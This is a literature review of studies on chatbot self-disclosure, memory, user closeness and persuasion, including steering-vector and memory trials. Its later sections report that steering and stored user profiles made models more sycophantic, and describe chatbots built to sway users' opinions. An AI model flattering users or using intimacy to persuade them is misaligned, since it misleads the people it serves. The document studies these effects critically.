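A chatbot's questions alone seem to draw out a good deal of disclosure. *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* (2022) analysed 60 conversations with Mitsuku, a social chatbot that predates large language models. Users did most of the disclosing, while the chatbot asked more of the questions and seldom disclosed anything in return. Users disclosed more when the chatbot asked more questions, but this was a correlation, and talkative users may have prompted more questions. The study still shows that people will confide in a chatbot that tells them little in return.

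Perceived responsiveness is the best-supported alternative for closeness. Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva tested it in two experiments with language-model chatbots that replied freely (*Can humans feel connected to AI?*, 2026). In the first, 163 people in Italy chatted for eight minutes about whatever they liked. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to be warm and empathetic and another to be factual and task-oriented, and left a third on its default settings. People felt closest to the warm version and rated it as more human-like and empathetic. The default version did about as well as the factual one, according to Dolan in PsyPost (*Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, 2026).

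The second experiment, with 158 people, varied the questions too. The chatbot asked either small-talk questions or deep ones adapted from the closeness-generating procedure, in either the warm or the factual style. Warmth again increased closeness. Deep questions did so only indirectly, by a route that resembles Reis and Shaver's model of intimacy:

deep questions → more disclosure by the user → greater perceived responsiveness → more closeness

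On this account, the user's disclosure gives the chatbot something to respond to, and that response produces much of the effect. Every step involves the user's disclosure, but the chatbot does not need to disclose anything. The experiment does not prove the whole chain, because Telari and colleagues randomly assigned only the questions and the style. People who disclosed more may have differed in other ways, including how responsive they tend to find others. In both experiments, participants were mostly young adults, and each had only one short conversation.

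*Can LLMs and humans be friends?* (Hong, Choi and colleagues, 2025) has conditions for both gradual disclosure and "reciprocity". In the first of its two experiments, 29 young adults in South Korea talked to GPT-4o, which they believed was a person. They worked through 33 of the 36 original questions in three increasingly intimate sets. On a seven-point scale, closeness averaged 2.27 after the first set, 2.68 after the second and 3.52 after the third. A rating of how much they liked the partner and would want to work with it rose less, from 4.63 to 5.30.

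The researchers conclude that gradually deepening disclosure increases intimacy. However, everyone went through the same three sets, and nobody spent an equally long session on small talk, so the design can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of time. Some of the increase may come from 45 minutes of acquaintance.

In the "reciprocity" conditions, Hong and colleagues gave the chatbot a persona whose traits and interests matched the participant's questionnaire answers, contradicted them or were neutral. The chatbot took part in the mutual disclosure in every condition, so the comparison tests similarity, not reciprocity. Participants felt closer to the opposite persona than to the matching one, whereas research on people finds that they tend to like those who resemble them. With 29 people in three groups, this result could easily fail to replicate, but one participant's complaint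 suggests a reason for it. The matching chatbot seemed to be pulling answers out of what the participant had written earlier and repeating them back.

In a second experiment with 53 participants, the researchers told some of them that the partner was an AI and had the model criticise and revise its own replies before sending them. Closeness again grew as the questions deepened, whether or not the personas matched. The revised replies seemed more natural and produced more intimacy early on. With the participants split into six groups, the experiment could have missed even a fairly large effect of knowing the partner was an AI.

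*Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, a demonstration by Park, Park and Seo from a Seoul laboratory, offers the cleanest comparison of disclosure with no disclosure. Two chatbots asked students the same questions about academic stress, but one shared its own worries before asking. Students who used the disclosing chatbot named their sources of stress more concretely. Estimates of their stress based on the conversations also matched a standard questionnaire more closely, with agreement within one point of 0.94, against 0.86 for the other chatbot. Disclosing first can therefore improve what a chatbot learns about a user, even when its questions stay the same.

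These studies suggest that a chatbot's own disclosure can get users to reveal more, although good questions may have much of the same effect. Closeness seems to depend more on whether users feel understood than on whether the chatbot discloses. Disclosure may sometimes increase closeness because it is a good response to what the user said, as when a friend answers bad news by describing a similar experience.

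### Confessions that fit the user

If that is right, a confession should work better when it bears on what the user has said. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people worried about their careers. Each person first described their worry in a preliminary chat. One group then talked to GPT-4o without a persona. A second group talked to a chatbot that could add brief, generic disclosures, such as saying it had felt that way too. For each person in the third group, the software generated five characters who had faced the same worry, such as a 26-year-old computer science graduate struggling to get into AI research, and the person chose one to talk to. The analysis covered 170 of the 210 people recruited.

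The generic disclosures added little rapport and did not reliably improve the experience. The matched characters did better than both alternatives, especially on relevance and users' sense of a bond. Part of this may be because users in the matched group chose their partner, while the other groups did not, and people often like what they have picked.

Oh and colleagues also used a language model to score how deeply the speaker disclosed in each turn. These scores show how users reacted to particular messages. The percentages below are the chance that the user's next message contained a deep disclosure.

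| Chatbot | After a deep disclosure by the chatbot | After any other message |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | Too few cases | 37.7% |
| Generic disclosures | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| Matched character | 62.0% | 24.9% |

Users confessed something themselves far more often after the matched character's confessions than after its other messages. With generic disclosures, there was almost no such difference. Disclosure reciprocity predicts this pattern, but users of the matched character didn't necessarily disclose more overall. After its ordinary messages, they disclosed less often than users of the chatbot without a persona. They would disclose deeply more often overall than those users only if the matched character made a deep disclosure in more than about 35% of its turns. It's also uncertain who influences whom, since both user and chatbot may become more personal when the conversation reaches a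 painful subject.

The finding by Hong and colleagues that people preferred a persona unlike themselves doesn't necessarily conflict with the matched character, because the two kinds of match are different. A character that shares someone's worry but differs in age or job has something new to say about it, whereas one that copies their tastes and values may only repeat what they already think.

Jeong and Jung, in *AI with Friends?* (2025), tested a smaller kind of disclosure on real users. In a randomised field experiment on a commercial platform in South Korea for chatting with AI characters, they assigned several thousand users to messages in which the character mentioned "my acquaintance", "my friend" or "my close friend". In their preliminary findings, these mentions increased engagement, mainly by making the conversation more intense once a user had replied. Mentioning a close friend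 did not work consistently better than mentioning a less close one, and reactions did not differ systematically among users with a longer history with the character.

This is useful evidence because the users had come to chat for their own reasons, and the invented friend was one small detail in an ordinary conversation. However, a longer exchange could reflect curiosity about the friend rather than closeness. An effect that appears mainly among users who reply is also harder to interpret, because the messages may have influenced who replied. Jeong and Jung suggest that plausibility limits how far such claims can go. Users can easily go along with a character that mentions a friend, but a description of an intimate friendship may remind them that the character has no friends.

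### When disclosure backfires

Chatbot disclosure had its worst result when it replaced emotional support. *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots* (2021) reports an online experiment in which people discussed something stressful with a chatbot or a human partner. The partner offered emotional support, a self-disclosure, both or neither. Support with a disclosure reduced worry more than support alone. But a chatbot that only disclosed reduced stress less than one that did not respond to the person's stress at all. A user who says her father is in hospital and hears only that the chatbot hates waiting for news has to deal with the chatbot's troubles as well as her own.

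The depth of a chatbot's disclosures can also be a problem. In *I'm Hurt Too*, a small interview study from 2023, 21 Korean participants told a chatbot about painful experiences. The chatbot disclosed either nothing, general views and preferences, or its own emotions and vulnerabilities. Its disclosures could make it seem empathetic and help people trust it. But participants believed that chatbots have no emotions and were uneasy when one talked as if it did, which got in the way of intimacy.

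Jang, Lee and Song, in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (2026), tried to find out where the line is. They had 193 Korean students go through a scripted session with an AI counsellor, represented by either a photograph of a woman or a picture of a faceless device. The counsellor covered the same problems in one of three ways. It presented them as facts, described a painful experience that someone else had told it about, or claimed the experience and the hurt feelings as its own. Jang and colleagues call the second version low disclosure and the third high disclosure. Average ratings of intimacy, on a seven-point scale, were:

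| Counsellor's picture | No disclosure | Low disclosure | High disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-like | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 |
| Human-like | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |

Claiming the pain as its own erased nearly all the counsellor's gain from the milder version when it had the machine-like picture, but got the highest rating when it had the woman's photograph. Trust in the counsellor's competence followed a similar but weaker pattern. Students did not rate deep disclosure as more inappropriate with either picture, so they do not seem to have objected to a counsellor oversharing in a first session. Jang and colleagues think a strong claim to feelings conflicts with the belief that machines can't feel, and that a human face reduces the conflict.

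The drop for the machine-like counsellor needs replication. The group with the 4.21 average had 31 members after the researchers excluded 21 others whose responses arrived in a suspicious burst and differed systematically from the rest. Moving from low to high disclosure also changed whose experience the counsellor described, so the students may have been reacting to an obviously false autobiography as much as to its depth. They replied by clicking prewritten buttons, so the experiment can't show whether they would have confided less. It also didn't test a counsellor without a picture, although many people use chatbots that don't have one.

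Too much sympathy can also spoil the effect. Participants in Hong and colleagues' experiments complained about a partner that agreed with everything they said. "I felt like I was the only one speaking sincerely," one wrote. Users may accept a chatbot's invented past and still notice that it would have given the same replies whatever they had told it.

Some features that keep a chatbot's disclosure from backfiring also make a false disclosure more believable. Jang and colleagues warn that a human-like picture can lend credibility to feelings and experiences that do not exist. Oh and colleagues warn that a character with an invented history of the user's own problem could lead the user to trust it too much or discourage them from seeking professional help. They consider career worries a comparatively low-risk subject and caution against assuming that such a character would be safe in clinical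 or other high-stakes settings.

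## What remembered details do to closeness and disclosure

A chatbot could tell any user that it hates waiting for news, but if it asks about a father's operation, it has normally stored something about that user. Developers of companion chatbots treat that difference as very important. *ZifaMem* (2026), a paper on a memory system for these chatbots, argues that forgetting the grief a user shared last week breaks the experience of companionship, while a single badly worded sentence rarely does. Several small studies suggest that remembered details make a chatbot seem more attentive, but two large randomised trials found that memory added little or nothing to closeness.

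### Callbacks in a scripted chat

In *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (Cox, Lee and Ooi, 2023), 169 people, mostly in their early twenties, discussed their dental flossing with a chatbot once a week for three weeks. Each chat followed a script and lasted three to five minutes. The chatbot quoted one group's words from the previous week exactly, with an introduction such as "Last week you said". It paraphrased what the second group had written, and with the third it mentioned the previous week's discussion only in general terms.

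After the last chat, participants who had received either kind of callback rated the chatbot as more engaged and more intelligent. But they were no more eager than the third group to keep using it, and they did not write longer replies. Cox and colleagues did not measure closeness. They asked six questions about privacy and found a clear difference on one. Participants whom the chatbot quoted worried more that it was collecting too much information about them. Average concern was still below the midpoint of the scale in every group, perhaps because most people don't consider their flossing habits very private. Cox and colleagues report no correction for testing so many questions, so the privacy result needs replication.

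Interviews with 15 of the participants help explain the ratings. After hearing all three versions described, everyone ranked the one without callbacks last. Ten preferred paraphrases and five preferred quotations. A paraphrase reminded one person of a friend recalling an earlier chat, while another complained that quotation made the chatbot's copying and pasting obvious. This is what we would expect if people value recall for the effort it seems to take, because an exact quotation shows the user that the chatbot stores text. But the ratings of the paraphrase and quotation versions did not differ reliably. Those who preferred quotations tended to see the chatbot as a tool and to trust their own wording over its summary.

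Some interviewees were pleasantly surprised that the chatbot remembered anything, which fits the idea that unexpected recall creates the most goodwill. Others found the surprise unpleasant. One called it "a little unnerving", and another was embarrassed to be reminded of never flossing. An accurate reminder can sound like a reproach when it concerns something the user wishes they had changed by now.

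The version without callbacks may have made the other two look better than they would in ordinary use. It returned to last week's subject without showing any knowledge of what the participant had said. One interviewee felt that their answers didn't matter to the chatbot, and another had forgotten their own answers and could not continue the discussion. The experiment therefore partly compares remembering with obvious forgetting, and Ray and colleagues found that such forgetting hurts when people do it to each other. A chatbot with no memory that started a new subject might have seemed less inattentive.

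### A promise to remember

Users also respond to being told that a chatbot will remember them, before it has recalled anything. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) had 127 people in the United States chat twice, about a day apart, with one of two chatbots. One introduced itself as a friendly companion that would remember what they shared and get to know them. The other introduced itself as a friendly stranger that would remember nothing and so would not judge them. Both asked the same questions, about loneliness and lost relationships in one session and about hobbies such as music and cooking in the other. Half the participants got the questions about loneliness first.

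Those participants were more comfortable confiding in the stranger than in the companion (an average of 5.92 against 5.20 on a seven-point scale). Neither chatbot had anything to recall in the first chat, so the difference must come from how each described itself. When the questions about hobbies came first, comfort did not differ reliably between the two chatbots. These participants were keener to continue with the companion than with the stranger, both after the first chat (5.48 against 4.43) and after the second (5.24 against 4.27). They also enjoyed the second chat more with the companion, even though it was about loneliness. Some said that easy topics had helped them open up later, which fits the gradual disclosure that social penetration theory describes.

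A promise to remember therefore seems to make an early confession riskier, just as a traveller might hesitate to confide in a fellow passenger who turned out to be a new neighbour. Participants wrote more to the stranger chatbot, about 84 words per session compared with 71, but this difference could be due to chance. Closeness rose from the first session to the second with both chatbots.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, because the introductions differed in other ways. The companion told returning participants that everything they shared "makes us closer", while the stranger promised not to judge them. In the second session, the companion displayed the previous chat above the new one, but it had no memory system to select details and bring them up. The stranger's promise was also not quite true. The researchers logged what participants typed to both chatbots, although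 they did not read it.

### What regular users say about memory

Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024) studied memory in CareCall, a public-health chatbot that was already in use. CareCall phones people to check on them and remembers certain topics, such as their health, between calls. The researchers concluded from 1,252 call logs and interviews with nine users that memory encouraged people to talk about their health and made the chatbot seem familiar, but also raised privacy concerns.

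The greater disclosure does not necessarily mean that users felt closer to CareCall. Memory may instead increase disclosure by giving the chatbot better questions. A chatbot that has stored a complaint about a sore knee can ask how the knee is, which is easier to answer at length than a general question about health. The conversations with Mitsuku showed that questions alone can draw out a good deal of disclosure.

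Users of companion chatbots describe memory in more personal terms. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 of them in early 2025, most of whom mainly used Replika. Several said a companion's recall of past conversations, together with its emotional tone and constant presence, made the relationship feel meaningful. Some felt "seen" or "heard" and shared more than they had intended. One was more careful with ChatGPT, describing it as a "very intelligent box that I put information into". But ChatGPT could already save facts about its users by then, so a companion's persona probably explains part of the difference.

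As Chiu and Foote expected, privacy was a source of anxiety, but several interviewees worried more that the company would lose their data than that it would collect too much, because they would lose the companion they knew if the conversations disappeared. This gives users a good reason to keep adding to the chatbot's memory, and some saw disclosing vulnerable information as a way to get better conversations and more support. They also felt safe from gossip because the chatbot did not know anyone in their lives.

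Most did not share everything, however. Some gave false names or separate email addresses, and others withheld photographs and surnames. A few deleted conversations to change what the companion "knew" about them. These precautions mainly protected them from being identified. A user who hides her surname from Replika can still tell it about her marriage, her health and her father's operation.

These accounts come from a small group of people, most of whom liked companions enough to keep using them. They show how users explain their attachment, but not whether the same people would have become less attached to a companion without memory. Memory can also irritate users, as with the badly timed callbacks described in Guo and colleagues' interviews. Measuring its average effect requires randomly assigning people to companions with or without memory.

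### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such trial, which varied both memory and relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning conduct that invites a social bond. The researchers recruited 2,028 adults, matched to the UK population on age, gender and race, to chat with a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session.

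To control how strongly the model sought a relationship, the researchers used a steering vector. This is a list of numbers that they add to a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing a reply:

steered activation = original activation + λ × steering vector

The researchers trained the vector on pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship and one that avoided it, and applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The number λ sets the vector's strength. At 0 the model behaves as usual. Positive values make it warmer, more humorous and more likely to express feelings, claim experiences and gradually disclose more about itself. Negative values make it colder and more formal. Participants could not easily undo the effect by asking the model to talk differently, which might have worked if the researchers had used written instructions instead.

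Each participant got one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). Separately, the researchers randomly assigned half of them to discuss emotional and personal matters and the other half to debate UK policy. They also gave half the participants a chatbot with memory. A separate model summarised each conversation, including facts about the user, the user's preferences and emotions, the advice the chatbot gave and anything the chatbot said about its own identity. The chatbot received these summaries in later sessions, with an instruction to use them.

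The table compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones, and compares memory with no memory. All ratings were on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Relationship-seeking against relationship-avoiding | Memory against no memory |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | No reliable effect |
| Likeable | +5.4 | No reliable effect |
| Helpful | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +3.0 |
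| AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +4.5 |

Relationship-seeking also increased all four of the trial's weekly measures of attachment. Participants felt more connected and understood (+10.3 points) and sadder that the week's conversations were over (+6.0). They relied on the chatbot a little more (+2.7) and felt slightly more comfortable sharing personal thoughts with it (+2.5). Comfort with sharing was already high, averaging 68 across all groups. This rating measures willingness to disclose, not how much participants disclosed.

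These figures contrast a friendly model with a deliberately cold one, so they overstate what a company would gain by making an ordinary chatbot friendlier. The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic. In separate tests, its sycophancy score, a measure of its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. Participants may have felt understood partly because the model agreed with them. The trial can't show how much of the effect came from the model's claimed experiences or its growing self-disclosure.

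#### The dose curve

Engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future were all highest at a relationship-seeking dose of 0.5 and lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that displays of emotion and claims of lived experience become off-putting once they exceed what people expect from a machine. Jang and colleagues saw a similar drop with their machine-like counsellor. The trial tested only five doses, so the true peak could be above or below 0.5, but Kirk and colleagues put typical 2025 models at about 0.3, which is fairly close.

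The appeal of relationship-seeking models faded with use. In the first session, participants found them 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding models, but by the twentieth the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as participants grew used to the relationship-seeking models and came to like the relationship-avoiding ones more. Sadness at the end of each week rose by about 1.9 points a week across all conditions, and slightly faster with relationship-seeking models, while the feeling of being understood declined by 1.7 points a week. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access.

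Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. They classified 23% of participants as following it. Relationship-seeking models raised that share by about 4 percentage points, or one additional person for every 23 exposed. But the classification depends on whether each person's liking and sadness rose or fell, so it counts slight changes as well as worrying ones.

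The researchers also wanted a sign of attachment that did not rely on ratings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing at once. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra pay, but 44% did it. In a parallel study, in which 1,506 people had only one session with the chatbot, the odds of a goodbye were about half as high. The difference suggests that the goodbyes reflected more than politeness, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

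Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm model, but they were also fairly common with the coldest one, so the friendly and cold halves of the scale did not differ reliably overall. Participants' emotional health and social lives were no better after a month with a friendly model than after a month with a cold one.

#### What memory added

Participants noticed the memory. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember their previous conversations, those whose chatbot had memory gave an average rating of 83.6, compared with 33.0 among those whose chatbot did not. But memory did not make the chatbot more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues report that memory improved some markers of the relationship but mostly had no detectable effect.

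The trial was large enough for these null results to be informative. It split participants in half by topic (emotional or political) and also by memory (with or without). The topic comparison's estimates for attachment had margins of error of just over 2 points. If the margins for memory were similar, a true benefit of more than about 5 points is unlikely on any measure where memory showed no reliable effect. By comparison, relationship-seeking raised the feeling of being understood by about 10 points.

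Giving the chatbot a memory led participants to see it as slightly more like a friend and to rate AI assistants in general as seeming slightly more conscious. Most still thought of the chatbot as more of a tool. A stable memory may be one of the things people expect of a person but not of a tool. If so, a memory feature could change how users think about a chatbot without making them much fonder of it.

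Participants could also mistake warmth for memory. Among those whose chatbot had no memory, people with a relationship-seeking model rated it 13.2 points higher for personalisation than people with a relationship-avoiding one. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this illusion may explain why real memory had so little effect, since friendly models already seemed to know their users. This can be only part of the explanation, because real memory raised the corresponding rating by about 50 points and attachment still hardly changed.

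The illusion can also lead users to misidentify why they feel close to their companions. Someone may say that she feels close to Replika because it remembers her, but a warm reply can make her feel known even when it would have suited thousands of other users equally well.

### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues tested memory in an experiment on relationship advice, where it ought to be useful. Participants chatted daily for 15 to 20 minutes on topics that included how they liked to receive affection, a time when someone had hurt them, and a difficult conversation they needed to have. The experiment compared the chatbot with memory, the one with a survey profile, and a control that started afresh each time.

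Participants rated their closeness to the chatbot after every session, again with seven pairs of overlapping circles. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a session in every group. Over the five days it averaged 4.18 with memory, 4.22 with the survey profile and 4.16 without personalisation. The gap between memory and the control was about 0.03 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.25. As in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants noticed the personalisation, rating both personalised chatbots as clearly more tailored to them than the control.

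Akbulut and colleagues attribute the rise in closeness to repeated exposure. This is the natural explanation, but the study had no comparison group that spent the five days without a chatbot, so some of the rise could come from answering the same question every day. Participants also found the chatbot more competent and more useful over time, again regardless of memory.

The researchers preregistered five main outcomes, meaning they published in advance what they would test, and they corrected those results for the number of tests. They did not correct the remaining analyses, which they describe as exploratory. Memory showed no effect on any preregistered outcome in the table, and every difference it did show came from the uncorrected, exploratory analyses. In the table, d is the size of a difference in standard deviations, as the researchers calculated it.

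| Outcome | Memory compared with the control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | No reliable difference | Preregistered, corrected |
| Self-reported disclosure | No reliable difference | Preregistered, corrected |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | No reliable difference | Preregistered, corrected |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | No reliable difference | Preregistered, corrected |
| Regret about sharing information | No reliable difference | Preregistered, corrected |
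| Counted disclosures | Rose faster (p = 0.011) | Exploratory, uncorrected |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | Slightly more (d = 0.17, p = 0.027) | Exploratory, uncorrected |
| Willingness to act on the day's advice | Lower on the first day (d = −0.35, p = 0.003) | Exploratory, uncorrected |
| Approval of seeking advice from chatbots | Lower after the study (d = −0.23, p = 0.003) | Exploratory, uncorrected |

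#### More disclosures, but no deeper by users' own account

The researchers counted disclosures by having a language model split participants' messages into short statements and pick out those that expressed feelings, opinions, personal experiences or facts about the speaker. The count rose by about 0.16 a session in the control group and 0.25 with memory. Over the whole study it averaged 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference of about 10% that narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for comparing three groups (p = 0.052).

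The extra disclosures were mostly opinions and personal experiences. Opinions included judgements about things other than the speaker, so calling a film terrible would have counted. In participants' own ratings, conversations became more intimate or deep at about the same pace in all the groups. People may share more without going deeper, although the disclosure counts and the ratings could also differ for other reasons.

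If the effect is real, the most likely explanation, which also fits CareCall, is that remembered details let a chatbot ask follow-up questions that prompt users to disclose more, even if they feel no closer to it. For example, if a user mentions on Monday that she argued with her sister, the chatbot can ask on Tuesday whether they have spoken since, and her answer will contain another experience or two.

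#### Suggestions about paperclips

After the last session, participants had to list up to 20 possible uses for a paperclip and were promised a bonus for each valid one. They could open a window with 20 suggestions from an AI assistant. Ten were sensible, such as resetting a router, and ten were meant to be impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread. The task tested whether personalisation would make people accept bad suggestions, and it did not. But the memory group accepted, on average, about half a sensible suggestion more than the control group.

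This is weak evidence of overreliance, since accepting a sensible suggestion was the best way to earn the bonus. The list was also the same for everyone and used nothing the chatbot remembered. At most, five days with a chatbot that had memory may have made people a little more willing to take ideas from an assistant. Even that is uncertain, because the paper reports more than a dozen exploratory outcomes, and a simple correction for that many would require a p-value below about 0.004. The results for sensible suggestions and counted disclosures both miss that threshold.

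The clearer exploratory differences are unfavourable to memory. After the first session, the memory group was less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them before they have built any rapport. That could be true of the survey profile, but the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. As the researchers also note, both personalised chatbots had different standing instructions from the control, and the wording may account for the gap. It could also partly explain other differences between the groups.

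By the end, the memory group also approved less of seeking advice or care from chatbots than the control group did. Approval had risen in the study as a whole, so memory may have slowed the rise. This result fits poorly with the idea that memory works mainly by creating a bond.

### Why memory did so little

Companion users credit memory with much of their attachment, yet people randomly assigned a chatbot with memory were hardly more attached than people assigned one without it. This may be because the trials were too short. After five days, or even four weeks, a chatbot has much less shared past to draw on than a companion someone has used for two years. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on AI support for mental health, notes that most research in that field still consists of single sessions and short studies. But it also reports that earlier improvements shrank or disappeared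 in the few studies with follow-ups, so longer trials might not find larger effects.

The four-week trial offers some evidence against the explanation that it was too short for memory to have an effect. Participants' sense of the chatbot as a friend settled within the first week and did not change reliably after that, and four weeks was long enough for relationship-seeking to affect attachment. Memory could plausibly need longer than warmth because a shared past accumulates, unlike a friendly manner, but nobody has yet shown that memory's effect grows in this way.

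Payment is a weaker explanation because it can't easily explain why warmth worked on participants and memory did not. Paid participants still became attached to the moderately warm models and gave up their own time to say goodbye. But they come back for the money, so these trials can't show whether memory would bring people back voluntarily. They also had not chosen the chatbot and may have cared less about it than a Replika user would.

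The assigned topics probably matter more. Akbulut and colleagues set a new topic every day, and participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues chose theirs from a menu. A user who starts a new subject gives the chatbot few natural occasions to bring up the last one, or to reveal that it has no memory of it. In the study by Cox and colleagues, by contrast, the conversation returned to flossing every week, so participants could tell at once whether the chatbot remembered what they had said. Half of Kirk and colleagues' participants discussed personal matters, where memory might have a larger effect, but the paper's main analysis did not test this.

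Akbulut and colleagues also discouraged the callbacks people are most likely to notice. They instructed the chatbot to use what it knew subtly and not to state that it had a summary of past conversations. Its first message each day had to introduce the topic without mentioning anything earlier, so it could not have opened on Friday by asking how the operation went. The result therefore applies to replies that quietly draw on the past, and much less to a chatbot that says "I remember".

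Perhaps memory has only a small effect on closeness and users overrate it. Closeness and stored memories both build up with use, so someone who talks to a companion every day will end up with a lot of each and may think one caused the other. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of social chatbots at two points in time, found that more intensive use at the start predicted more disclosure later, but more disclosure at the start did not predict more intensive use later. The study did not assign anyone to heavier use, so other differences between light and heavy users could explain this result, but the result fits the view that repeated conversation matters more than what the chatbot retains.

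Memory that tailors replies in the background probably has a small average effect over a few weeks. The results of both trials support this, even though they used different models, topics and measures. There may still be an effect too small for them to detect. Akbulut and colleagues designed their study to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations or more, but finished with about 330 people in each group instead of the planned 380.

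Neither trial tested explicit callbacks in a long relationship, and these may matter mainly when they stop. In the experiment by Ray and colleagues, being forgotten hurt people, but being remembered did not benefit them. If people respond to chatbots in the same way, giving a chatbot memory would do little for new users, as in the trials, but removing it would hurt established users. That would also explain why the people Chiu and Foote interviewed were so afraid of losing their companions' memories.

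## Whether closeness turns into influence

A user who feels close to her chatbot might take its advice about her father's care, adopt its opinions, buy what it recommends, or keep talking to it when she had meant to stop. Each of these outcomes needs separate evidence. Researchers can infer little from an experiment on political opinions about whether a lonely user will cancel a subscription.

To show that closeness itself produces influence, researchers would have to make one group of people feel closer to a chatbot than another group does, then compare how the groups behave. Few have done this. Most experiments vary something that often accompanies closeness, such as warmth or personal information, or measure a chatbot's influence on people with no prior relationship with it. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon project on how emotional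 attachment develops and whether it makes people more open to harmful suggestions. The researchers are starting with court documents and simulated conversations because they have little access to private chats.

### Accepting advice

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover the risks of a new flood barrier. A chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same counterarguments with everyone, but one version added praise and emojis, another explained the arguments in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies, a third did both, and a plain version did neither.

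The plain chatbot was the most persuasive, though the version with both warmth and tailoring did about as well. With only one of the two, the chatbot lowered confidence in the experts by about 7 points less than the plain version did, on a scale from 0 to 100. The tailoring was heavy-handed. The chatbot announced that it would explain things based on the participant's background, which may have looked like a sales technique.

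Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed what participants decided. With every version of the chatbot, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat, while 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. The experiment had no group that reconsidered without a chatbot, so some people may have switched just because the researchers asked them twice. Still, the chatbot seems to have strongly influenced people who had used it for a few minutes and had no reason to feel close to it.

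Participants also had little reason to care whether they were right about a flood in an invented city. The longer trials by Akbulut and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues used more personal subjects, but they too found little effect on whether people accepted a chatbot's suggestions or relied on it.

### Changing opinions

Research on personalised persuasion tests whether information about a person helps an AI persuade them. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that short messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological traits were more persuasive than untailored ones.

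Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4 (*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, 2024; published in 2025). Some opponents received personal information about the person they were debating. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people agreed more with their opponent afterwards were 81.7% higher than in debates between humans. If the probability were 50% with a human opponent, it would be about 65% with GPT-4.

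That figure combines the effect of personal information with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a human. Without the information, GPT-4's odds were 21.3% higher than a human's, a difference that could have been due to chance. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 gives about 1.5, so the information may have raised GPT-4's odds by about half. But each condition had only 150 debates, so this estimate is very uncertain.

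*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included demographic and political details. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion, and no personalisation method added more than 1 point in any experiment. By comparison, models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points in total, and telling them to use facts and evidence added another 2.29.

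These results conflict less than they seem. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with personal information to AI without it, which is the comparison that matters for a memory feature. The 81.7% figure comes from comparing AI with humans, and an estimate from 300 debates can easily be too high. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports another null result, in which messages that GPT-4 tailored using up to nine personal attributes worked no better on average than a well-written generic message.

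The survey argues that researchers should ask which kind of personalisation works best. GPT-4 dialogues that addressed people's own conspiracy beliefs reduced those beliefs by about 21%, and the effect lasted at least two months. A chatbot that has a person's exact reason for a belief can respond to that reason instead of a common one. But without a comparison group that got equally good generic arguments, such a result can't show how much the personal detail contributed.

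These experiments suggest that knowing a few facts about someone adds little to an AI's persuasiveness. They did not test whether people give more weight to an argument from a chatbot they feel close to, because the participants were strangers to the AI. A companion's memory might also be much richer than the data in any of these experiments, holding two years of confidences, including fears and family quarrels.

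### Memory and agreement

A memory feature may affect a user's opinions more by making the chatbot agree with her than by helping it change her mind. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 people at US colleges, who sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then had five models give advice on personal conflicts, with and without these chats as context, and used another model to judge whether each reply found any fault with the person asking.

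Short profiles of the user, like those a memory feature produces, were linked to the largest increases in agreement for three models: 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Some models also agreed more after long synthetic conversations unrelated to the user, so personal information is only part of the cause.

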